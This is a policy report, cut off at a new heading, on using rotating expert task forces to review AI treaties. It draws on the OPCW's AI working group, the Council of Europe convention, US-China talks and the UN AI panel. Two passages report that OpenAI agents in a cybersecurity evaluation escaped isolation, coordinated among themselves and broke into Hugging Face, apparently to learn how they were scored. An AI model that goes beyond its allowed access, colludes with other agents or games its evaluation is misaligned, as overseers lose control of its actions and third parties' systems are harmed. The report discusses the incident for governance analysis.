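# Rotating Expert Task Forces as a Way to Keep AI Treaties Up to Date

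## What an expert review body does for a treaty, and why AI makes it hard

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. States often argue for years before settling the rules of a treaty on a dangerous technology, and the rules can become outdated as the technology keeps developing. For treaties on artificial intelligence (AI), one possible remedy is to have rotating expert task forces re-examine the rules. These are small groups of specialists from different countries and technical fields, and their membership changes on a schedule. The task forces report on what has changed, and the states, or a body the states have empowered, then decide whether to change the rules.

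The term "rotating expert task force" describes a combination of practices more than an established institution. Treaties on chemical weapons, the ozone layer, shipping and doping in sport already use some of these practices, such as temporary expert groups, fixed terms of office and quick procedures for changing technical rules. Most of the evidence on whether the combination would work for AI therefore comes from outside AI.

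### The parts of a treaty

The main text of a treaty contains the obligations, the definitions, and the procedures for changing or leaving the treaty. Many treaties on technical subjects also have a technical annex, which contains lists, limits and methods, such as the list of controlled chemicals or the way a laboratory must test a sample. The states that have joined the treaty, known as the parties, make decisions at a regular meeting, the conference of the parties. Between meetings, the treaty's permanent staff, the secretariat, collects reports and prepares papers. Some treaties also have a review conference, often every five years, where the parties review the whole treaty.

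The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has all of these. Its main text bans the weapons, and an annex lists the chemicals that need the closest monitoring. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the convention.

Changing a treaty's main text is slow. After a state proposes an amendment and the parties negotiate and adopt it, the amendment goes to each government for ratification, the state's formal consent, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. It usually takes effect only once a set share of the parties has ratified it. Even then, under the general rule in article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), it doesn't normally bind a party that hasn't accepted it, so two versions of the same treaty can be in force at the same time for years.

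Treaty amendments can take years to come into force. In July 2005, the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material agreed by consensus to extend the convention, which had mostly covered nuclear material in international transport, to material and facilities inside each country. The amendment needed ratification by two thirds of the parties and did not take effect until May 2016, almost eleven years later.

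Drafters know this, so they put the details that will become outdated fastest into an annex, which states can often change by a simpler procedure. In some treaties, a change to an annex takes effect unless enough states object. An expert review body is mostly useful where such a procedure exists. Without a simpler procedure, its members can identify the right change within six months and still wait a decade for the rule to change.

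### Two jobs called review

Diplomats use "review" to mean two things. Compliance review checks whether states are doing what they promised, through national reports, questions from other parties or on-site inspections. Rule review checks whether those promises still address the threat. The rotating task forces discussed in this report do rule review.

Suppose an AI treaty requires every party to notify the secretariat of any training run above a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Compliance reviewers would look for runs that a state had failed to report. But suppose better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match the original 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold, without its state having to notify the secretariat. Every party would be in full compliance,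 but the rule would no longer cover the models that its drafters were worried about. Only rule review would find this problem, and it would probably recommend a lower threshold or a different measure.

Inspection and rule review also call for different people and provoke different resistance. Inspectors need access to a particular country's facilities and may end up accusing it of a violation. Rule reviewers need to know the state of the technology everywhere but accuse nobody, so governments ought to find their work easier to accept. It can still harm their interests, because a lower threshold may affect one country's companies and spare another's, and officials can usually work out whose before the experts have finished writing. The two jobs also overlap, since inspectors' findings are some of the best evidence that a rule has stopped working.

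### The task force and what can rotate

An expert review body is a group of specialists that examines developments and either advises on changes to the rules or decides them. States create such bodies under a treaty or through an international organisation. A task force is an expert group with a single subject and an end date, and a permanent body usually creates it.

A review begins when the conference of the parties, or a standing scientific board, writes terms of reference that set the expert group's questions, membership, powers and duration. Governments or the secretariat nominate candidates, sometimes from a roster (a standing list of qualified people). The group gathers evidence, debates it and reports to the conference, whose members may amend the annex, ask for more work or take no action.

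Rotation is the planned replacement of members, and it can apply to people, countries or technical fields. Rotating people is most useful where knowledge goes out of date quickly. A researcher who left an AI laboratory five years ago knows a rather different field from today's. Countries rotate partly for fairness and partly because a group of twenty cannot seat a hundred and fifty states at once. If seats pass between them, each state can expect a turn. Fields rotate because different threats require different expertise. A task force on AI-assisted biological weapons needs virologists, while one on break-ins by software agents needs people who defend networks.

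A body can rotate in one of these ways and stay fixed in another. The ambassadors on the UN Security Council change, but five countries have permanent seats. Designers of an AI body would have to choose what to rotate, and each choice has a drawback. If people change too often, nobody remembers why the group set a limit where it did. If seats pass strictly by country, the best-qualified candidate may come from a country without a seat that year. If the fields change with every task force, members may start with little shared vocabulary.

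### Why AI strains the design

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI models, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, published that month by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

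Those scores are fourteen months apart. If a treaty adopted in July 2025 had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on Tier 4, its negotiators would have set the threshold at ten times the best score at the time, and might have thought they were being cautious. Before the second annual conference of the parties, the strongest model would have far exceeded that threshold, and the test would have been useless for setting a new one. A five-yearly review conference would still have been almost four years away.

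A treaty threshold has to use something measurable, and benchmarks such as mathematics tests are among the main candidates. Skill at mathematics is not itself a threat, though, and a benchmark score is at best a rough guide to the harm a model could do. Experts reviewing an AI treaty would have to replace the test every so often, as well as change the score that sets the threshold.

A better number also doesn't solve the problem of behaviour that no drafter thought to list. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR published its investigation in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated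 had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, their main motive was to learn how they were being scored.

A treaty limit on what a single model can do would have been a poor fit for this episode, since much of the trouble came from agents acting together. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would not have covered it, because it happened during testing. Much of the evidence must have been on a private company's computers, so treaty experts with no right to see those records would have learned of the episode at about the same time as newspaper readers.

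Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, links the difficulty of keeping pace with AI to the Collingridge dilemma, named after a 1980 work by David Collingridge. Regulators who act early don't know what a technology will do, but if they wait to find out, it becomes established in ways that make it harder to regulate. Rule review may offer a partial solution, because a state that can correct a bad first guess has less reason to wait, but only if the correction arrives before the next large change in the technology. In AI, those changes may be only months apart.

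### The Council of Europe's convention

Another way to cope is to write rules so general that they rarely go out of date. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union, took this approach in the first binding treaty on AI, its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. States that ratify it must keep AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

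Work on the treaty began in September 2019, when the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether a legal framework was feasible. In a 2021 consultation with more than 200 participants, some respondents, particularly from companies and the technical community, worried that rigid rules could not keep pace with the technology. Negotiations started in earnest only in spring 2023, partly because European Commission officials had deliberately slowed them while waiting for a mandate from the EU's member states. According to the drafting committee's web page, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The first signatories included the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. The process took five years from the first committee to the first signatures, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about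 midway through.

The negotiators had to trade precision against the number of countries willing to join. Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments preferred broad membership to an ambitious text. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also pressed for flexibility. Civil society groups warned that the treaty could be reduced to a declaration of principles. The final treaty is technology-neutral and based on principles, which Hoxtell considers a strength because new technical developments don't disrupt it. But Hoxtell also expects exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit its effect. Those exemptions make the convention less useful against AI threats, because private companies build the most capable models and armed forces are among the users that other states fear most.

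An expert review body would have little to work on in the convention, which has no computing threshold to lower and no list of dangerous capabilities to extend. The nearest thing to a technical annex is HUDERIA, a legally non-binding method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The drafting committee that developed it finished its mandate in 2025, and a steering committee for new digital technologies has taken over.

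The convention provides for a conference of the parties. Under article 23, the parties are to consult on problems in applying the treaty, on possible additions and amendments, and on significant legal, policy or technological developments. They also report on their own implementation, which is compliance review. So the conference could ask for expert advice on whether the treaty still fits the technology. Acting on that advice would be harder, because under article 28 an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

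Signing does not bind a state to the convention either. The treaty enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In November 2025 Hoxtell judged that its future value would depend on whether ratifications extend beyond Europe. China took no part in the negotiations, so there is still no AI treaty that both it and the United States have signed.

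### The US–China dialogue

Those two countries have a newer and much looser arrangement. China's commerce ministry described a first dialogue on AI, held within a round of trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

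The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what sort of notification each side would give. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article reports a warning from Christopher LaRoche, writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. An expert task force would be well suited to deciding which events deserve an alert and revising that list as agents learn to do new things, but neither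 government has announced one.

Some of the planned agenda comes closer to expert review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His agenda also included checks on advanced systems before release, though China's public summary did not list them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation could start with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. That seems a realistic start, but it falls far short of letting foreign experts propose rules.

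The governments disagree about where this should lead. According to Stan's report, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three days after the White House released the fact sheet, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the exchanges but wanted the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, but there is no UN treaty on AI for the panel to help revise.

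It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the meeting and Xi called for coordination on safety, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. A Reuters story on his remarks, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no session of the dialogue.

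The agreement on military AI has the same gap as the incident channel. Someone would have to work out which operations count as major and how much a human must do to count as involved, then revisit the answers as armed forces automate more of their planning. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

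## How a temporary expert group works: the chemical weapons treaty's review of AI

Specialists working in the United States and China spent 2025 reviewing AI together for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), although the two countries have announced no joint expert group on AI. They sat on the OPCW's Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, which had fifteen members and a one-year mandate. The group is one of the closest existing examples of an AI task force attached to an arms control treaty. Its job was narrower than reviewing an AI treaty would be, because it studied how AI affects the ban on chemical weapons and had no AI rules to revise.

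### The board and its temporary groups

The OPCW has a permanent Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts, who come from all regions and serve limited terms. They advise the Director-General, who heads the secretariat and passes their advice on to the 193 states in the convention. The board has to follow every scientific development that might affect the treaty, so it can't study most of them in much depth.

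When a subject needs more attention, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group of board members and outside specialists. According to Hotchkiss and Clapham's *Temporary working groups of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board*, the Director-General writes the terms of reference in consultation with the group's chair. The group then works for a fixed period, often two years, and presents its findings to the board before the Director-General considers them. The Director-General set up the AI group under a standing power in the board's terms of reference, so it required no new negotiation among states.

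Five earlier groups finished their work between 2013 and 2023, on subjects such as verification (checking that states comply) and the analysis of biological toxins. A sixth, on chemical forensics, ran from January 2024 to the end of 2025. One of its four areas was future capabilities, mainly the effect of machine learning, so for a year the OPCW had two temporary groups studying related questions.

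According to the group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the board discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and recommended further assessment in 2018. In April 2024 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, invited ten experts to The Hague for two days of discussion. That July he told the Executive Council, the smaller body of states that oversees the OPCW between annual conferences, that he would create a working group on AI.

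### The terms of reference

Arias gave the group six technical areas to examine. Two concerned how chemists plan and make substances, including in automated laboratories that people can operate remotely. The other four were data reliability, predicting chemical properties, combining readings from several sensors, and using simulations in training. In each area, the group had to describe what AI had newly made possible, which obstacles remained, and which non-technical factors might speed up or slow its adoption.

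He also asked six questions about the treaty and the organisation:

- What signs could reveal misuse of AI?
- Which AI tools were mature enough for the OPCW to use?
- How would AI change the chemical industry?
- How might it help or hinder verification?
- Which existing safeguards on AI could help prevent misuse?
- How could the OPCW promote responsible use?

The group was to finish with a list of short- and long-term actions. Arias could add questions through the board while the group worked. After one year, he and the board would review the work and decide whether the group should continue, with new terms of reference if necessary.

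He did not ask the group whether the convention's rules should change. The chair could perhaps have raised this, since the terms allowed the group to consider other relevant applications of AI, but the questions steered the members towards advising the secretariat.

### Who took part and who paid

Twelve of the group's fifteen members came from outside the board, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slides on the finished work, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, was a board member who worked for the consultancy Accenture in Germany. Her deputy, Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco, came from outside the board. Eight members worked at civilian universities. Others came from Google DeepMind, the software company Chemical.AI, the Austrian armed forces and a Chinese government-linked research academy.

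The OPCW counts 14 states as represented, although the members' employers were in only 12 countries. It probably counted members by nationality. For instance, the slides list Michael Kuiper as Australian, though he worked for Google DeepMind in the United Kingdom.

The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted one of its meetings. Support from both the United States and China is encouraging for anyone who wants to bring their experts together. But the funding was voluntary, and if a treaty relies on donations for its reviews, the next one may have no sponsor.

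### Twelve months of work

The mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. The members held an informal video meeting in January, but their first full meeting was on 9–11 April, more than a quarter of the way through the mandate. They met again in June in Shanghai, at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS countries (a grouping that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). Their last meeting was on 16–18 September, and Mousannif chaired it because Müller-Buschbaum could not attend, according to an OPCW (2025) summary of the meeting.

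The full meetings took nine days in total. Between meetings, the members held biweekly video calls from March to November to keep up with the field. They also heard 26 presentations over the year: ten by members, thirteen by invited experts and three by secretariat staff, who explained what inspectors need and what limits they work under.

Four subgroups divided the technical areas according to their members' expertise. A small subgroup can write about laboratory robots without waiting for the people who work on sensors, but its views can also end up being presented as those of the whole group. The group addressed this risk by discussing the subgroups' findings in plenary and adopting them by consensus. Some members then met in December to draft the report.

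Members contributed at different times and through different channels, so the group used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to combine their contributions into draft text. Anthropic released the model on 29 September 2025, eleven days after the last full meeting. The group also used it to keep the documents consistent with one another over several months, and human experts made the final decisions.

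The members thought this produced better work than either people or AI could have managed alone, but they describe no comparison that would test the claim. More interestingly, they observe that groups tend to lose the reasons for their decisions between meetings or when people leave, and that an AI tool with access to the working documents can preserve some of them. Such a tool could help any body with rotating members, provided somebody permanent keeps the documents after the group has gone.

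### The sixteen recommendations

The OPCW published the report in March 2026. It runs to about 120 pages, and the group sorted its recommendations into five types.

| Type | Number | What the group recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Keep following AI in general, and automated laboratories in particular |
| Outreach and engagement | 4 | Work with international bodies, AI developers, software vendors and journals; draw up a list of warning signs of misuse |
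| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process states' declarations, find inconsistencies and help identify chemicals |
| Organisational readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists, build a secure chatbot for staff, train inspectors with simulations and study possible future threats |
| Capacity building | 2 | Help states use AI safely and recognise misuse; pair states that have advanced AI with states that are still developing it |

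Half of the recommendations, those on verification and on readiness and training, are about how the OPCW itself could use AI. For example, states regularly declare their chemical activities, and the group wants software that would translate these declarations, extract the data and make them searchable, with an expert checking each record. This would be useful, but it would do more to modernise the OPCW's administration than to address a new threat.

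None of the sixteen recommendations would change the convention's text or its lists of chemicals, which only states can amend, through separate procedures. Most are addressed to the OPCW or its secretariat, and only the last gives states a direct role in setting something up. A government that disliked the report could ignore it without breaking any obligation.

The group recognised that AI might help people find dangerous chemicals that are missing from the lists. The convention already covers part of that problem, because it defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. Arias restated in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. An attack with a new poison designed using AI would therefore violate the ban even if the poison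 wasn't on the lists. The lists still matter, since they determine much of what states declare and inspectors check. But an outdated list would weaken this treaty less than an outdated threshold would weaken an AI treaty, if the threshold alone determined which models the rules covered.

### The response so far

On 10 March 2026 Arias told the Executive Council that the report was online, but that the board still had to formally adopt it and he then had to endorse it. He wanted states to have it in the meantime as a basis for discussion.

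The secretariat briefed the Council at the same session. Eighteen delegations, including those of the United States, China and Russia, made statements on emerging technologies, but the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records no decision on the subject. Germany welcomed the recommendations and a new post of AI Advisor, and said it expected the secretariat to take "concrete steps" (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*). The post fits the group's call for more expertise on the staff, though it may have been in preparation well before the group's report came out.

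The EU was similarly positive. It said that experts should monitor AI thoroughly and continuously, and offered further voluntary funding (Attas, 2026, *Statement of the European Union*). Since the EU had helped to pay for the group, its approval is fairly weak evidence of the report's quality.

The board was due to meet on 5–8 May 2026. The Director-General normally replies in writing after such a session. Arias did so in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), about two months after the board had finished its report. It is unclear whether the board adopted the AI group's report in May, or whether the Director-General has endorsed it. In 2025 the OPCW also ran the process to appoint its next Director-General, so someone other than the person who commissioned the work may have to act on it.

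Even the steps that did happen were slow. The group's report was published twenty months after the group was announced, and six of those months passed before its mandate began. AI models nearly solved the hardest part of FrontierMath in less than twenty months.

### For and against an end date

The group concluded that, given the pace of change, "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient". The argument is hard to fault, even though experts have an obvious interest in recommending more work for experts. The members held their last full meeting before the release of the model they used to help write the report. Any description of what AI could do in chemistry in September 2025 was going to need revision within a year or so.

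That is a reason to review AI repeatedly, but not necessarily to keep one group permanently. An end date makes a group finish its work. It probably also makes recruitment easier, because a researcher at a company such as Google DeepMind may agree to nine days of meetings and some calls but refuse an open-ended appointment. Temporary groups also give the organisation access to specialists it has no permanent room for. A board of 25 that covers all the science relevant to chemical weapons could hardly reserve twelve seats for AI specialists.

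Governments may also find a temporary group easier to accept, because it can't gradually acquire powers they never meant to give it. If they dislike its work, they only have to wait for its term to end.

The main drawback of a temporary group is weak follow-up. The group's mandate had been over for more than two months when Arias presented its report to the Council. By then, no member had the formal task of explaining the recommendations, checking whether the secretariat carried them out, or correcting them when the technology changed. Mousannif helped present the findings afterwards, but a treaty should not have to rely on former members' goodwill.

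The board keeps some of the AI group's knowledge after the group ends. Imee Su Martinez, who sat on the group, chaired the board's April 2025 session, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). She and the two other board members on the group could tell the rest of the board why the group had chosen one recommendation over another, at least until their own terms ended. The board's secretary, Peter Hotchkiss, also provides continuity between temporary groups. This is a sensible way to preserve knowledge, but it depends on very few people.

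The OPCW's history suggests that subjects do come back after a group dissolves, but slowly. A group on investigative science, which finished in 2019, and a later group on toxins both pointed to the importance of chemical forensics, and the forensics group started in January 2024. In 2018, the board recommended that it and the secretariat keep assessing AI and related fields. The AI group's report describes a two-day workshop in June 2022 as the step that implemented this recommendation. A four-year gap may be acceptable for some branches of chemistry, but in AI it would cover the whole period from models that could barely write a coherent page to the eve of ChatGPT.

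### Options for continued monitoring

The first recommendation is to keep monitoring AI through regular assessments by secretariat staff, meetings of experts, focus groups of the Scientific Advisory Board, or any combination of these.

OPCW staff could monitor AI the most continuously, and probably the most cheaply. They already have some tools for this, including an AI-supported platform, introduced in 2025, that scans scientific publications, patents and news for technology inspectors might use. But the staff mostly know chemistry, and the group pointed out that many of the important advances in AI come from outside that field. An AI Advisor would help, but one person has limited contacts and some blind spots. Staff also work for the Director-General, which makes it harder for them to say that the organisation is falling behind.

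Meetings of experts are quick. The OPCW published its account of the April 2024 meeting on 23 May, a month after it ended. The organisers can invite different people each time, which keeps the expertise current. But two days leaves little time for more than exchanging views, and nobody is responsible for the subject once the meeting ends.

A focus group of the board would retain the most institutional knowledge and have the clearest route to the Director-General. But it would have to draw on the board's existing members, only three of whom served on the AI group. It would soon need outside help, which would make it similar to another temporary working group.

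The terms of reference also allowed the existing group to be extended with new questions. The members did not propose this. An extension would have kept a team that already worked well together, but it would also have meant relying for longer on fifteen people chosen for what they knew at the end of 2024.

A combination seems best. An adviser could follow the field from week to week, a short meeting of outside experts could check the adviser's conclusions each year, and the Director-General could create a new temporary group when they found a change too large for either to assess. The group left the choice open, however. It recommended "periodic" assessments without giving an interval, and it named no event that should trigger a new review. Given the gap between 2018 and 2022, these omissions look serious. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid them by putting both a date and a list of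 triggers in the text, so that a review would start even if officials were busy with something else.

### How far the example carries over to an AI treaty

The group noted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Its members could therefore take the chemical weapons ban as settled and examine how AI, as an outside technology, affects it. Reviewers of an AI treaty would first have to decide what the rules should restrict, and then find a measure that still worked after the next generation of models.

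Experts on an AI treaty task force would also face more resistance. The OPCW group reached consensus on hiring data scientists, improving software and talking to vendors, none of which would stop a company from training or selling a model. Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe the group's analysis as "policy-neutral" and leave political considerations to the Director-General and the states. Experts who had to recommend a lower limit on computing power would find it harder to stay neutral. The group's consensus is therefore weak evidence of how well fifteen experts would agree on binding limits.

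Access to evidence may be the largest difference between this group and one reviewing an AI treaty. The group learned about AI from its members, published research and invited speakers. Speakers came from Google DeepMind, IBM and the chip maker Nvidia, but no member or speaker is listed as affiliated with OpenAI or Anthropic. The terms of reference gave the group no right to test unreleased models or see a company's records. It could still give the OPCW useful advice, because much of what matters for chemical weapons was visible in scientific journals and commercial products. Reviewers of an AI treaty would need to know what the most capable models could do before those models were released, and the companies that hold this information could decline an invitation to share it.

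## How experts are chosen across countries and fields

An expert group that helps set binding limits on AI needs members who understand the most capable systems and are free to report what their own government or employer would rather not hear. Enough governments must also consider the selection fair. No selection method meets all three requirements well.

### Four ways to fill a seat

Governments can nominate the experts. This helps with acceptance, because officials tend to trust a report more when someone they sent helped write it. The experts' competence depends on how well each ministry knows the field, and a state with few AI researchers may have no obvious candidate. Independence suffers most, since a nominee who hopes for a second term or a good job at home has reason to avoid embarrassing the government.

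With an open call, anyone qualified can apply. The call reaches people no ministry would have thought of, and those chosen don't owe their seats to any government. But someone still has to narrow many applications to a few names. Whoever does this screening has much of the power over who is chosen, and governments that dislike the result can blame the screening.

Appointment by one official is the quickest method. After the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on advanced AI, and an interim version came out in May 2024, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. An official can choose for competence without negotiating over regional representation, but other governments have less reason to accept the result. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific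 Assessments of AI's Risks*, point out that the UK set the procedures unilaterally and that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The UK also gave Bengio full editorial control, which probably protected the text from interference by British ministers or anyone else, but a different official could have picked a chair who was easier to influence.

States can also hold elections, usually to elect other states that then choose or oversee the experts. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes how the International Civil Aviation Organization's elected council of 36 states appoints its expert body on air navigation. Experts chosen this way have a strong mandate, because even the governments that lost the vote had a chance to win it. But diplomats trade votes for reasons unrelated to science, and a council can decline to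 reappoint experts whose findings it disliked.

### How the UN selected its AI panel

The UN combined parts of all four methods for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to launch an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to weigh their expertise in AI and related fields, their interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. He also had to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states.

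No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Every candidate had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures current. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and all 40 terms end on the same day.

The call for applications to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

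Those reviewers had some interests of their own. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026), Tony Oweke describes UN bodies competing for AI mandates and shrinking donor money. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, reports that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The phrase "due consideration" reads like a compromise between the two positions.

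On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The US delegation also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had selected the members, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

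The UN could have addressed the complaint about transparency by, for example, publishing a shortlist and the reasons for the final choice. But no selection method would have addressed the complaint about overreach, because the United States objected to the UN having such a body at all. That objection matters for treaty design because US companies make most of the strongest models.

Ukraine abstained because it saw a potential conflict of interest in one candidate, Andrei Neznamov, who was nominated by Russia and is a managing director at Sberbank, a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 experts at once, which stops states from striking out their rivals' candidates one by one. But a state with doubts about one expert can express them only by withholding support from the whole list.

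### Who got the seats

A cap of two members per nationality guarantees at least 20 nationalities among 40 people. The UN panel has 37, according to its own list, *Panel Members*. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and every other nationality has one. The panel has 21 men and 19 women.

By UN regional voting group, 15 of the panel's members come from Western Europe and allied countries such as Canada, Australia and the United States. Ten come from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The Western group has about 15% of the UN's member states and 37.5% of the panel's seats. It also has a large share of the world's leading AI researchers, so the distribution of seats falls somewhere between one based on the number of states and one based on the number of experts.

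Nationality is a poor guide to where someone works. Six members from other countries hold posts at US universities, including a Senegalese and a Latvian computer scientist who are both at Princeton. Their backgrounds differ from those of their American colleagues, but they probably have a similar perspective on AI research. A computer scientist working in Dakar might notice problems that one at Princeton would miss, and a quota based on nationality does not ensure that such a person gets a seat.

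Most members are computer scientists, though the panel also has a philosopher, physicists, a physician and a journalist. That range suits its mandate, which covers the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. It would suit a treaty on AI threats less well, because only one member's biography mentions cybersecurity and none mentions biological weapons. The biographies are short and may leave out relevant experience, but a treaty body would need to make sure it had expertise in both areas.

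### How the panel works and what it has produced

In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The resolution required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The two explained the panel's methods to the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

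The panel has seven working groups:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability.

Members ranked the working groups and picked the one where they thought they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After meeting in person in Madrid in April, the panel added a small editorial group to make urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. Most members had two or three meetings a week, which was a heavy load for people with other jobs.

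Letting experts choose their own groups is quick and easy, and they know their own strengths better than a secretariat does. But it leaves the balance within each group to chance. Bengio mentions no rule that would stop all the members with company ties from joining the group that assesses what AI can do.

The panel works by consensus, but no member has a veto. Before publication, each member could sign off on the text or have a disagreement recorded at the end, and none recorded a disagreement. Ressa warned the Assembly that agreement among 40 people pushes a text towards the centre, and called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) likewise claims only a broad consensus, and members are not expected to endorse every point.

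The panel released the report on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which clear evidence may arrive too late for policymakers to use. Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the same resolution created. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

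The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between reports. The first came out on 21 September and covered the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concludes that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents. The panel reached that conclusion in about two months, which is fast for a UN body of 40 people.

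Two limits in the resolution separate the panel's work from treaty review. The panel may cover only non-military AI, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio told the Assembly that the panel makes no recommendations because making them would quickly politicise it. Later in the same meeting, China's delegate still hoped for recommendations that were "practical, effective, and actionable". An expert group attached to a treaty would have to make recommendations, so it would lack this protection against politicisation.

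### Members with ties to AI companies

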